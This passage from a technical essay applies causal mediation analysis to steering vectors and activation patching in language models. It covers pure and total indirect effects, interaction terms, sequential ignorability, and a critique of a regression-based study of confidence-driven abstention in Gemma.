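Activation patching produces both mixed runs. Inserting the mediator's steered value into an unsteered run gives Y(0, M(1)), and subtracting the ordinary unsteered outcome from it gives the pure indirect effect. Inserting the mediator's unsteered value into a steered run gives Y(1, M(0)), and subtracting it from the ordinary steered outcome gives the total indirect effect.

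The refusal example from the introduction to patching gives only one of these measures. Steering raised the score difference from −2 to +3, and returning one head to its unsteered value lowered it to +1. The head's total indirect effect is therefore 2, and the pure direct effect, which passes through everything else, is 3. We need the fourth run to find the pure indirect effect. If inserting the head's steered value into an unsteered run raised the score difference only from −2 to −1.5, the pure indirect effect would be 0.5 and the interaction 1.5, so most of the head's effect would depend on other changes that steering makes.

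Researchers who patch between two prompts usually call one prompt clean and the other corrupted. Denoising means putting a clean value into the corrupted run, and noising means putting a corrupted value into the clean run. If the steered run is treated as the clean one, denoising gives the pure indirect effect of steering and noising gives the total indirect effect. But many people would call the unsteered run clean, and then denoising gives the total effect and noising the pure one, so stating which value went into which run is safer. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the output of a normal run minus the output with the mediator overwritten, which can also give either quantity, depending on which run counts as normal.

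Pearl proved that the total effect of going from one condition to another equals the pure indirect effect of that change minus the pure direct effect of the reverse change, which explains the swap. In the worked example, switching steering off while M keeps its steered value changes Y from 5 to 2, a pure direct effect of −3. The pure indirect effect of switching steering on is 2, so the total effect is 2 − (−3) = 5. Similarly, the total indirect effect of switching steering on is the pure indirect effect of switching it off, with the sign reversed. Choosing between the pure and total measures therefore means choosing which run to treat as the baseline.

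Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, which gives each patient both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. With a network, four runs of the same prompt are enough to compute every quantity in the table except the controlled direct effect.

### From gender bias to a general method

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Their treatment was a change to the prompt. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

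They measured the pure indirect effect by keeping the word "nurse" but giving a neuron or attention head the value it takes when the word is "man". For neurons, they used 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions. For attention heads, they used sentences where swapping "she" for "he" changes which person the pronoun seems to refer to. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

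For the attention heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues called this surprising because the network is highly nonlinear. They worked out that the effects add up exactly only if changing the mediator shifts the output by the same amount whether or not the rest of the model has received the treatment. The pure and total indirect effects are then equal, and the interaction is zero. They checked that this held approximately in their data, but it may not hold for other prompts or treatments.

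### Why every component has a bypass

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examined how often the condition fails. They point out that the residual stream gives every component a bypass. Whatever a researcher does to one attention head, the treatment still passes it through the rest of the stream, which includes the output of the other heads in its layer, and later layers process the sum. The same is true of an MLP block. Noising, which they describe as the current default for scoring components, therefore measures the pure indirect effect plus an interaction with the bypass.

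They also derived what controls the size of the interaction. Let z be the residual stream just after the component has written to it, and let Ψ(z) be the output that the later layers compute from it. Write δ_M for the change that the treatment makes in the component's own contribution, and δ_B for the change in the rest of the stream. If the stream is z₀ in the untreated run, the four runs put it at z₀, z₀ + δ_M, z₀ + δ_B and z₀ + δ_M + δ_B, the corners of a parallelogram. The interaction term is

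[Ψ(z₀ + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z₀ + δ_B)] − [Ψ(z₀ + δ_M) − Ψ(z₀)].

The bracket on the left is the total indirect effect and the bracket on the right is the pure one. Both measure the result of the same step, δ_M, from different starting points. The results differ only if the slope of Ψ along δ_M changes as the stream moves along δ_B, and a change of slope is curvature. Integrating this change over the parallelogram gives

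interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the average over the parallelogram of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ. It follows that

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram).

In the worked example, δ_M has length 2, δ_B has length 1, and the product term MB gives Ψ a curvature of 1, so the bound is 2, which equals the interaction.

The interaction is zero if the treatment doesn't change the component, if it doesn't change the bypass, or if the effects of the two changes add. Later layers in a real transformer contain normalisation, attention and nonlinear MLPs, so we have no general reason to expect the effects to add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested simpler artificial models, made by compiling 129 small programs into transformers with Tracr. This tool stores each variable in a subspace perpendicular to the others. In 99 of the 129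 models, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input. A patching method that works well on such models may therefore be untested on cases with interaction.

For steering, the bypass includes the added vector itself. Unless later components cancel it, δ_B is at least roughly as large as the steering vector, so the bound allows a large interaction when steering is strong. At low doses, δ_M and δ_B should both shrink roughly in proportion to the dose, so the bound falls with the square of the dose while the total effect usually falls in proportion to it. The two measures should then agree better, as they did in the worked example at a = 0.1. Because this is only an upper bound, strong steering can still produce little interaction if the later layers are nearly linear in the relevant directions.

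### How far the two measures diverge in practice

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both indirect effects for every attention head on several tasks and compared the resulting rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two measures put the heads in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. In the smallest standard GPT-2, the correlations were:

| Task | How the two prompts differ | Rank correlation |
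|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Completing a sentence with the right one of two names | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word replaces a profession | 0.603 |
| Giving an end year later than the start year | The start year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| Completing a sentence with the right one of two names | New names replace all the old ones, with no name repeated | 0.509 |

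The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

The two versions of the name task use the same model and the same kind of sentence, but changing the comparison prompt lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. The amount of interaction therefore depends on the contrast the researcher chooses as well as on the network. This dependence helps explain why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction among attention heads, since changing a single pronoun makes both δ_M and δ_B small.

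Rank correlations can exaggerate the problem because most heads contribute almost nothing to a given task, and reordering heads with near-zero effects lowers the correlation without changing any conclusion. But the important heads in the name task also moved in the ranking. Each sentence in this task mentions two people, repeats one name, and should end with the other. The figures below are in units of the score difference between the two names, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with new names in the comparison prompt. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

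| Head | Known role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the correct name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Copies the correct name to the output | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L3H0 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L10H7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

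L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads on the pure measure and twelfth on the total measure. L9H6 falls from second on the pure measure to 142nd on the total measure, and its effect changes sign. Setting only L9H6 to its treated value raises the score, but in a fully treated run the score is slightly higher if L9H6 keeps its untreated value. L5H5 and L3H0 have almost no effect alone, because their outputs help only when other parts of the model are processing a sentence with a repeated name. The total measure includes this interaction in each head's effect.

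Neither measure can replace the other. An earlier study assigned 26 heads to the circuit for this task and classified nine of them as detecting and tracking the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 on the total measure, but only one of them, L5H5, does on the pure measure. Several backup heads rank much higher on the pure measure than on the total measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should study the interaction rather than try to remove it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that the interaction term carries clinical information even though statisticians often treat it as a nuisance.

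These experiments changed prompts rather than adding steering vectors. The algebra applies to any pair of conditions, including steered and unsteered runs, but the effect sizes may differ. The pure indirect effect also varied a lot across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, its standard deviation was larger than its average. Large interactions of opposite sign on different prompts could average to nearly zero, so the spread of the interaction is worth reporting too.

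### What this means for comparing two directions

Using only one measure can make a shared component look exclusive to one direction. Suppose a head responds to two steering directions, v and w, each with a total effect of 4. The head and its bypass produce v's effect only in combination, while either one alone is enough for w.

| Direction | Pure direct effect | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
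|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| w | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The head appears to carry all of w's effect and none of v's when only pure indirect effects are measured, and the opposite when only total indirect effects are measured. Either result alone could wrongly suggest that v and w use separate routes, even though the head can carry either effect. Computing both measures for both directions reveals the overlap. Some redundancies, such as a third component that contributes only when two others are blocked, show up only in experiments that block several components together.

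The definition of separate routes allows for this case and counts the head as part of w's route. Blocking the head alone does not weaken w's effect, but blocking it when the bypass is also blocked removes the effect. The pure indirect effect is useful here because it measures how much of the effect the head carries when every path around it is blocked.

When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and the indirect effect divided by the total can be negative or exceed 100%. In Pearl's account of a classic example, a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots directly while also preventing pregnancies, which themselves cause clots. The same could happen with a steering direction if one component pushes towards refusal and the bypass pushes against it. Shellenberger (2024) warns about such percentages in teaching slides on mediation and advises against using the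 proportion on its own as evidence for or against mediation.

A comparison of two directions should therefore report both indirect effects for each direction in the units of the output. Percentages can be added but should not replace these values. The simplest way is to publish the outputs of all four runs for each prompt, along with the steering strength. Readers can then compute the pure effects, the total effects and the interaction, and check whether a component that seems to mediate only one direction's effect by one measure of indirect effect also does so by the other.

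## Sequential ignorability and what control of the network removes

In medicine, statisticians have to estimate the averages of the two mixed outcomes, Y(1, M(0)) and Y(0, M(1)), from patients' observed outcomes. The estimates are correct only under strong assumptions about who receives the treatment and what else influences the mediator. A researcher who can patch a network can produce the mixed outcomes directly, so fewer assumptions are needed.

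### The two parts of sequential ignorability

Let A be the treatment that a patient receives, M and Y the mediator and outcome that follow, and X the characteristics that the researcher measured before treatment, such as age. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define sequential ignorability by two conditions. Both must hold for all doses a and a′, every mediator value m and every x:

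{Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A | X = x (ignorability of the treatment),

Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a, X = x (ignorability of the mediator).

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among patients with".

Ignorability of the treatment means that, among patients with the same measured characteristics, who took the tablet is unrelated to how their blood pressure or stroke risk would respond to it. This fails if doctors give the tablet to frailer patients and the researcher has not measured frailty. Ignorability of the mediator means that, among similar patients on the same treatment, blood pressure varies as if it had been assigned at random. This fails if smokers have higher blood pressure, and also more strokes at any given blood pressure, and X does not include smoking.

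Imai and colleagues add a third condition, positivity:

P(A = a | X = x) > 0 and P(M = m | A = a, X = x) > 0.

Every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment and, under each treatment, some chance of having each value of the mediator. Otherwise the researcher has no data on some combinations of patient type, treatment and mediator value.

Under these assumptions, the mediation formula gives the average of a mixed outcome:

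E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₓ Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m, X = x] · P(M = m | A = a′, X = x) · P(X = x).

It takes the average outcome at each mediator value among patients on dose a, and weights it by how common that value is among similar patients on dose a′. Suppose that a trial of similar patients gives these results:

| | Share with normal blood pressure | Stroke risk if normal | Stroke risk if high |
|---|---|---|---|
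| With the tablet | 80% | 2% | 6% |
| Without the tablet | 40% | 4% | 10% |

The overall stroke risk is 2.8% with the tablet and 7.6% without it. If patients took the tablet but kept their untreated blood pressure, their risk under the formula would be 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 6% = 4.4%. The tablet lowers the risk by 4.8 percentage points, of which 3.2 are the pure direct effect and 1.6 the total indirect effect.

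### Why randomising the treatment is not enough

When a coin toss decides which patients get a treatment, the treatment is ignorable because nothing about the patient influences the toss. A mediator such as blood pressure may still not be ignorable, because it isn't assigned at random.

Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), who randomly showed 136 students one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers expected the second report to make students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about order. But whichever report they see, conservative students may care more about order and, in some cases, sympathise more with the Klan. This would hide part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

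*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) shows how much a trial can establish about indirect effects when only the treatment is randomised. If the mediator and outcome are both binary, the range of average indirect effects consistent with the data always includes zero, so the trial cannot determine even the effect's sign. In a simulated population where the true total indirect effect was 0.301, the range was −0.175 to 0.825.

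Randomising the mediator in a second experiment helps but does not solve the problem. Suppose that in 30% of people the treatment raises the mediator by one unit, and each unit of the mediator lowers the outcome by one. In the other 70%, the treatment does not change the mediator, and each unit of the mediator raises the outcome by one. On average, the treatment raises the mediator by 0.3, and a unit of the mediator raises the outcome by 0.4. Two separate experiments would find both effects positive, yet the average indirect effect is −0.3, because the treatment changes the mediator only in people whose outcome the mediator lowers.

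A researcher could make the same mistake with a network by averaging a steering vector's effect on a head over many prompts, averaging the head's effect on the output over the same prompts, and multiplying the two averages. The product can have the wrong sign if the vector moves the head mainly on prompts where the head has an unusual effect on the output.

### Consistency

All of these calculations also assume consistency, which links potential outcomes to observed ones. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) states it in two steps: a patient with A = a has M = M(a), and if that patient also has M = m, then Y = Y(a, m). This requires one well-defined version of each intervention. "Blood pressure of 120" is not well defined if reaching it through exercise leads to a different stroke risk than reaching it through a second drug.

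Brain experiments show how demanding the assumption is. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto discuss one in which researchers used magnetic pulses to alter activity in a brain region while people decided whether to reject unfair offers of money. The results apply to the region's normal function only if people behave the same way whether the activity arises naturally or from the pulses. The researchers made this more plausible by having everyone wear the same apparatus without knowing whether it was active, but such devices are hard to aim precisely.

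### The dispute over cross-world independence

The most disputed assumption lies inside ignorability of the mediator, which lets the dose a′ for the outcome differ from the dose a for the mediator. Nabi and Benkeser list it separately as cross-world ignorability:

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′) | X, for a ≠ a′.

For example, among similar patients, the blood pressure that a patient would have without the tablet must tell us nothing about the stroke risk that the patient would have with the tablet at a fixed blood pressure. The proof of the mediation formula in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) shows where this assumption enters. Leaving out X, the steps are:

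E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a′) = m] · P(M(a′) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(a, m)] · P(M(a′) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] · P(M = m | A = a′).

The first line only groups patients by the mediator value they would have on dose a′. The next line stops conditioning the average outcome on that value, which is valid only under cross-world independence (or a weaker version for averages). The last line replaces potential outcomes with observed averages, using consistency and the independence conditions that involve one dose at a time.

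Pearl defends the assumption by writing each variable as an equation with its own error term, which stands for every influence outside the graph:

M(a′) = f_M(a′, ε_M) and Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, m, ε_Y).

If the error terms are independent, then M(a′) and Y(a, m) are independent at all doses. In his view, people can judge independence between potential outcomes only by thinking about such equations. He also argues that the mixed outcome answers practical questions. In his example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin. A manufacturer that wants to remove this side effect needs to know how well the drug would work if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug.

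Robins and Richardson object that no experiment on the treatment and the mediator could test the assumption. A trial that randomises both can test for ordinary confounding, because a difference in outcomes between people assigned to a mediator value and people on the same treatment who reached it naturally reveals a common cause. To test cross-world independence, however, researchers would have to observe a patient's mediator without treatment and then treat the same patient as if the first period had never happened. Robins and colleagues consider this possible only in the rare case where a valid crossover trial is feasible. Robins's causal model therefore does not assume independence across different doses, and without that assumption the data usually give only a range for the pure direct effect. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) likewise notes that researchers cannot enforce the assumption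 by randomisation or falsify it.

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes two ways the assumption can fail. In the familiar one, the treatment affects a variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. If the tablet makes people dizzy, they may exercise less, which raises their blood pressure and also directly raises their stroke risk. How much a person would exercise with the tablet and how much they would exercise without it depend on many of the same traits, which makes M(0) and Y(1, m) dependent. Measuring exercise doesn't fix the formula, because the researcher sees each person's exercise under only one treatment.

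Ordinary experiments cannot detect the other kind of failure. Andrews and Didelez imagine a gene that damages knee joints, so carriers walk more slowly. Knee replacement removes this effect because the new joint is artificial, but carriers scar badly after surgery, which lowers their quality of life. The gene therefore affects walking speed only in people who have not had surgery, and affects quality of life at a given walking speed only in people who have. Within either group, walking speed and quality of life have no hidden common cause. But M(0), the walking speed without surgery, and Y(1, m), the quality of life with surgery at walking speed m, both depend on the gene. Robins and colleagues built a similar example around a treatment for river blindness.

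These hypothetical examples show that ruling out ordinary confounding is not enough to estimate the effects, although cross-world independence is sufficient but not necessary. Pearl's assumption of independent errors may be true in a given study, but the trial cannot confirm it, so people who make it are relying on their knowledge of the subject.

### The same assumptions in a network

In a steering experiment, the researcher sets the steering strength and can run every prompt at every strength. Ignorability of the treatment therefore holds without randomization, as long as the researcher does not tune the strength to each prompt or discard prompts based on the steered model's answers.

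Whether the other assumptions hold depends on how much of the input we hold fixed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a paper on the statistics of experiments inside networks, points out that a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation and the output. Randomness enters only when the researcher samples inputs and interventions. Given the full prompt, M(0), M(1) and every Y(a, m) are constants. A constant is independent of everything, so ignorability of the mediator and cross-world independence hold trivially.

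Positivity fails, however. Suppose that on one prompt a head has the value 0.4 without steering and 1.9 with it. To estimate Y(1, M(0)), the mediation formula requires the average outcome of ordinary steered runs on this prompt in which the head's value is 0.4, but every ordinary steered run on it gives 1.9. Within a prompt, the formula works only if steering leaves the mediator unchanged, in which case the indirect effect is zero.

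But the researcher can produce Y(1, M(0)) directly by patching the value 0.4 into a steered run of the same prompt, and so doesn't need the formula. The dispute about cross-world independence therefore doesn't affect this experiment.

Pooling prompts to restore positivity can go badly wrong. Consider two prompts and one head that takes the values 0 and 1:

| | Head without steering | Head with steering | Steered output if the head is 0 | Steered output if the head is 1 |
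|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both ordinary steered runs give an output of 3. Returning the head to its unsteered value lowers the output to 1 on each prompt, so the total indirect effect is 2. In the pooled ordinary runs, the steered output is 3 whatever the head's value, and the head is 1 in half of the steered runs and half of the unsteered runs. The formula therefore estimates Y(1, M(0)) as 3 and the indirect effect as 0. It fails because the prompt influences both the head and the output, just as smoking influences both blood pressure and strokes. Conditioning on more features of the prompt makes independence more plausible but leaves less variation in the mediator, and conditioning on the full prompt leaves none. This trade-off constrains regression on measured mediators but not patching.

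Patching also handles variables like exercise in the tablet example, which are common in transformers. An early head may respond to steering and affect both a later head and the output. When the researcher returns only the later head to its unsteered value, the early head keeps its steered value and still affects the output by other routes. The resulting change in the output is the correct indirect effect through the later head, although that head may only be passing on what the early one computed.

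Some papers on networks still use the older assumptions. *CausalPrune* (2026), which removes image tokens from models that process both images and text, derives its direct and indirect effects from the mediation formula. It justifies cross-world independence partly by assuming that the noise terms in the network's equations are independent. A deterministic network has no noise once the full input is fixed, and extra runs could produce the mixed outcomes directly. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) proves ignorability of the mediator for a network in which every path from input to output passes through a layer of concepts. It still has to assume positivity, because its training uses mediator values drawn from a separate model.

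The comparison between a trial and a network is then:

| Assumption | Randomised trial | Network, with the full prompt fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorability of the treatment | Holds because of the coin toss | Holds because the researcher sets the dose |
| Ignorability of the mediator | Fails if an unmeasured cause affects both mediator and outcome | Holds trivially |
| Cross-world independence | Untestable without a valid crossover trial | Holds trivially |
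| Positivity | Holds if similar patients vary enough | Fails if steering changes the mediator, but direct runs do not need it |
| Consistency | Depends on how researchers change the mediator | Holds for a complete activation, but may fail for a summary of one |
| No carry-over between periods | Often doubtful in a crossover trial | Holds if every run starts afresh |

### A crossover trial without carry-over

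Patching has a close counterpart in the crossover design that Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto proposed for human subjects. It has two periods:

1. The researcher randomly assigns each person to treatment or no treatment, then records the mediator and the outcome.
2. The researcher gives each person the opposite treatment while holding the mediator at its recorded value, then records the outcome again.

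The second-period outcome is Y(1, M(0)) for people who started without treatment and Y(0, M(1)) for people who started with it. The total indirect effect is the average first-period outcome of those who started with treatment minus the average second-period outcome of those who started without it.

The design works only if the first period does not affect the second and if setting the mediator to a value has the same effect as the mediator taking that value naturally. Imai and colleagues call this assumption consistency and no carry-over. Without it, the second period adds no information, and the range for the indirect effect is as wide as in an ordinary trial. The design gives average effects if the assumption holds on average, and individual effects as well if it holds for every individual.

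People remember things, so carry-over is hard to exclude. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers a crossover design for surveys and suggests interviewing people again weeks later, which raises the cost. For studies of hiring discrimination, Imai and colleagues suggest a design in which researchers would send employers the real résumés of Black applicants, then send the same résumés under typically white names to different but comparable employers. The applicant's qualifications stay at their natural level while the apparent race changes, and no employer sees the same résumé twice.

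A network satisfies the no-carry-over assumption exactly if each run starts from the original prompt with no stored activations, because its weights do not change between runs. The assumption holds for every prompt, so the order of the runs does not matter and the researcher can measure the effect on each prompt as well as the average. Repeating the unsteered run at the end is an easy way to check that the software carries nothing over. Continuing the same conversation would break the assumption, because the model would then read text, and usually stored activations, from the steered part.

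### What control of the network leaves open

Experimental control lets researchers determine the effect of a chosen mediator, but they still have to choose which mediators to study. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto argue that the choice depends on the theory under study. For a child's flu vaccine, a virologist would choose antibodies, while a social scientist might choose whether the parents signed a form about the risks, because signing it could discourage them from getting the child a second dose.

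In a network, the choice is harder because several sets of components may each be enough to produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it lets many incompatible explanations fit the same network. The paper cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many such explanations, even in networks with random weights. Even if every patching result in such a search is correct, the results may not single out one explanation.

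Control of the network also doesn't fully guarantee consistency. Overwriting a head's complete output with the value it already has changes nothing, because later layers receive the same numbers. But researchers often choose a summary as the mediator, such as the projection of a head's output onto one direction, and many different outputs can have a projection of 2. A researcher could shift the current output along the direction until its projection is 2, or paste in an output from another prompt whose projection is 2, and the model might respond differently to each. "Setting the projection to 2" could describe either intervention, so a paper has to specify which one it used. Even a fully specified value can be unnatural in combination with the activations around it.

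Generating text reintroduces randomness, because the model usually draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities and then reads that token as input. If steering changes the third token, everything from the fourth token onwards depends on the new text as well as on the vector. A head's "unsteered value" at the twentieth token could then mean either its value on the text generated in an unsteered run or its value when the model reads the steered text without the vector. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by scoring only the first token or by using the same fixed text in both runs, but they then learn less about how steering changes whole answers.

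Fixing the random seed makes each run repeatable, but the average of Y(1, M(0)) over many seeds can depend on the researcher's choice of whether the steered and unsteered runs share a seed. Using separate seeds gives what Nabi and Benkeser call an interventional effect, which replaces M(0) with an independent draw from its distribution. This effect needs no cross-world assumption, but it measures what happens when the mediator's whole distribution changes, not when each run's mediator returns to the value it would have had without steering.

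Finally, every average depends on the population of prompts. Asiaee recommends declaring the distributions of inputs and interventions over which each reported score is averaged, because changing either one changes the claim. If a head carries most of a refusal vector's effect on requests for weapons and none of it on requests for medical advice, its average share depends mainly on the mix of prompts. Two vectors could likewise have separate routes on one set of prompts and shared routes on another.

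## Measured mediators and sensitivity analysis

A researcher who patches a mediator can observe the mixed outcomes directly. Some steering studies only record the mediator and use regression to estimate how much of the effect passes through it. These estimates depend on sequential ignorability, as mediation estimates from a clinical trial do, even if the researchers have access to the network's weights.

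### Steering a model's confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked whether a model's confidence determines when it declines to answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all had one. They measured confidence from the probability the model gave each option number as its next token, rescaled to match how often the model was right.

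They built the steering vector from the confidence margin:

m = (highest confidence in a real answer) − (confidence in abstaining).

They chose 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions from those the model had answered correctly, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. They scaled this vector to 3% of the size of the residual stream, multiplied it by strengths from 0.5 to 2 in either direction, and added it at one layer at a time on 500 other questions.

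Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate was 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Without steering, it was about 28%. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as it abstained less. Because the model received the same questions with and without the vector, this is good evidence that the vector changes how often the model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues then used mediation analysis to test whether the vector does this by changing confidence.

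### The regression model

Let X be the steering strength, from −2 (low confidence) to 2 (high confidence), and let Y be 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it answers. The first mediator is the change in the margin from the unsteered run to the steered run:

M₁ = (change in highest confidence in a real answer) − (change in confidence in abstaining).

The second mediator represents a change in the model's policy, meaning the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Kumaran and colleagues fitted two logistic curves that predict abstention from C, the highest confidence in a real answer. One curve uses unsteered runs (subscript b, for baseline) and the other uses steered runs (subscript s). The mediator is the gap between the curves:

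M₂ = σ(α_s + β_s C) − σ(α_b + β_b C),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then estimated four regressions, written here without intercepts, as in the paper:

M₁ = a₁X + ε₁,
M₂ = a₂X + ε₂,
logit P(Y = 1) = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂,
logit P(Y = 1) = cX.

The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The effect through confidence is a₁b₁, where a₁ is the change in M₁ per unit of steering and b₁ is the change in the log-odds of abstaining per unit of M₁. Similarly, a₂b₂ is the effect through policy. The direct effect is c′, and the total effect is c.

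| Path | Coefficients | Effect on log-odds | Effect divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through confidence | a₁ = 0.11, b₁ = −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through policy | a₂ = −0.0038, b₂ = 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct | c′ | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total | c | −0.82 | 100% |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by moving confidence from abstention to the real answers and leaves the policy largely unchanged.

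### Why the paths do not add up

The three paths sum to −1.09, but the total effect is −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the gap to the logit link and say that the relative contributions remain interpretable.

The logit link can produce a gap in this direction. Logistic regression models each decision as a hidden score plus random noise, and its coefficients are in units of that noise. Leaving out the mediators turns the part of their variation that steering doesn't explain into extra noise, so the effect of steering looks smaller. The coefficient shrinks roughly by a factor of √(1 + V/3.29), where V is the variance that the mediators add to the score and 3.29 is the variance of standard logistic noise. To shrink −1.09 to −0.82, V would have to be about 2.5.

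The gap therefore does not prove an error, but it makes the percentages unreliable because the paths and the total are in different units. Dividing by the sum of the paths instead of by c gives 50% for confidence, 20% for policy and 29% for the direct effect. Another common method subtracts the direct effect from the total, which leaves −0.50, or 61% of the total, for the two mediators together, compared with the published 93.3%. In a linear regression, these methods would all agree.

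The ratio between the two indirect effects, about 2.5 to 1, is the same whichever total we divide by. But a supplementary analysis raises a doubt about the policy path. The direct effect was −0.30 with the confidence mediator and a measure of question difficulty in the regression, and −0.32 with both mediators and no difficulty measure. If M₂ carried part of the effect that M₁ missed, we would expect including it to bring the direct effect closer to zero.

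### A mediator that nearly restates the outcome

A more serious problem is the definition of M₁. Gemma used greedy decoding, which means that it always gave the most likely token as its answer. It therefore abstained exactly when its confidence in abstaining exceeded its confidence in every real answer, which is when the margin was negative. The rescaling does not change the order of the options. Since M₁ is the change in the margin, it follows that

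Y = 1 exactly when (unsteered margin) + M₁ < 0,

provided that the most likely token is one of the five option numbers and there are no ties. Kumaran and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their definitions. The averages they publish fit it too. The unsteered margin averaged about 0.37 − 0.25 = 0.12, and a strength of −2 lowers the margin by about 0.22 on average. This makes the average margin negative, and the model abstained on most questions at that strength.

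Three invented questions show what the regression can and cannot detect:

| | Unsteered margin | M₁ | Steered margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 | Abstains |
| Question 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | Answers |
| Question 3 | 0.30 | −0.35 | −0.05 | Abstains |

Questions 1 and 2 have the same M₁ but different outcomes, because they start from different margins. The regression includes M₁ but not the unsteered margin, so it can't predict these outcomes perfectly, and other terms such as c′X can account for some of the remaining variation. If we added the unsteered margin, it and M₁ would together predict every decision, and the logistic coefficients would grow without limit.

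We can also work out the true mediated share without a regression. Returning M₁ to zero in a steered run would restore the unsteered margin and therefore the unsteered decision. The total indirect effect through M₁ is thus 100% of the effect on every question, and the pure direct effect is zero. The regression instead gave 67.1% and a direct effect clearly different from zero. But we would learn little about Gemma from a share of 100%, because it means only that the model chooses abstention when abstention is its most likely answer.

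M₂ has related problems. Kumaran and colleagues fitted the steered curve to the same abstentions that M₂ is supposed to explain. The curves also leave out the model's confidence in abstaining. Suppose C, the highest confidence in a real answer, is 0.35 with and without steering, and steering lowers the confidence in abstaining from 0.40 to 0.20. The model then answers instead of abstaining. Because C has not changed, this appears in the curves as a new policy, although the model still picks the most likely option. The drop in confidence also raises M₁ by 0.20, so it contributes to both mediators.

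Kumaran and colleagues recognised this kind of problem in another part of the study, where they told OpenAI's GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold. Confidence measured in those runs correlated with abstention at −0.91. They called it post-decisional because it already reflected the decision, so they used confidence from earlier runs in which the model could not abstain. But M₁ comes from runs that include the option to abstain, so it is open to the same objection.

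Medical researchers sometimes face a milder version of this problem. *Cognitive impairment as a mediator of treatment discontinuation after intracerebral hemorrhage* examines whether cognitive impairment leads patients to stop treatment, but one of the recorded reasons for stopping was being cognitively unable to comply. It therefore repeats the analysis without the patients who stopped for that reason. The confidence study has no equivalent remedy, because the margin determines every abstention.

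For the same reason, M₁ cannot help separate two steering directions. Any vector that changes whether Gemma abstains must change the sign of the margin on some questions, whatever components it acts through. All the routes have already merged at M₁, so every such vector would appear to work through confidence.

### Hidden causes of the mediator and the outcome

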